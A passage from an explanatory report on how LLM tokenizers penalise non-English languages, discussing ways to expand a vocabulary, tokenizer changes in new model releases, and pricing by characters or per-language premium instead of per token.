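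The usual solution is to keep the old vocabulary and extend it. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes this for a model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. The developers continue the old tokenizer's merges on multilingual text, so most existing tokens survive and keep their embeddings. Each new token's embedding starts as the average of its pieces' embeddings. The developers then train only the embeddings, and finally train the whole model on a balanced mixture of languages. The stages that turn the model into an assistant come afterward.

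The last stages take a lot of compute. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) expanded Llama 3's vocabulary from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, then trained even a small model, with about a billion parameters, for 30,000 more steps. Another approach trains a second network to produce suitable embeddings, but *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) points out that every step of that training requires running the whole language model forwards and backwards.

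Churchill and Skiena tried to add tokens without training the model. Each new token stands for one character that the old tokenizer splits into several tokens. For each one, they ran the model on the old pieces, averaged its internal states, and estimated an embedding that would produce a similar state by itself. In 12 languages, a small Llama model often had similar internal states for the original and shortened texts, but they did not measure the quality of its answers. The method also needs a model that has already seen the language in training, and it does not add tokens for whole words.

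Companies do change tokenizers when they release new models, which is the easiest time to do it. *M-GATE* (2026) found that Claude 4.7 and 4.8 use a different tokenizer from earlier Claude models, one that splits text more finely.

### Charging for content instead of tokens

A provider could remove the extra charge without changing the tokenizer by charging for something other than tokens, most easily characters. Petrov and colleagues calculated premiums for a model that reads one character at a time, and charging per character would produce the same premiums. Shan would cost 1.42 times as much as English, compared with 15 times on GPT-4's tokenizer. But Simplified Chinese would cost only about a third as much as English, because each character carries more meaning. Charging per byte would return the Shan premium to 3.94.

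Providers could also keep charging per token but divide the price by each language's measured premium. GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens would become about $0.50 for Odia, so the same content would cost about as much in Odia as in English. Providers would need to identify the language of each request and decide how to price mixed text, such as Bengali questions full of English code.

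Other customers or the provider would have to cover the computing cost of the extra tokens. If a tenth of a service's content were in languages with a premium of 2, the service would process 10% more tokens than if all of it were in English, and a uniform price for content would have to be about 10% above the English price. Odia speakers would still wait longer for answers and fit less text into the context window.
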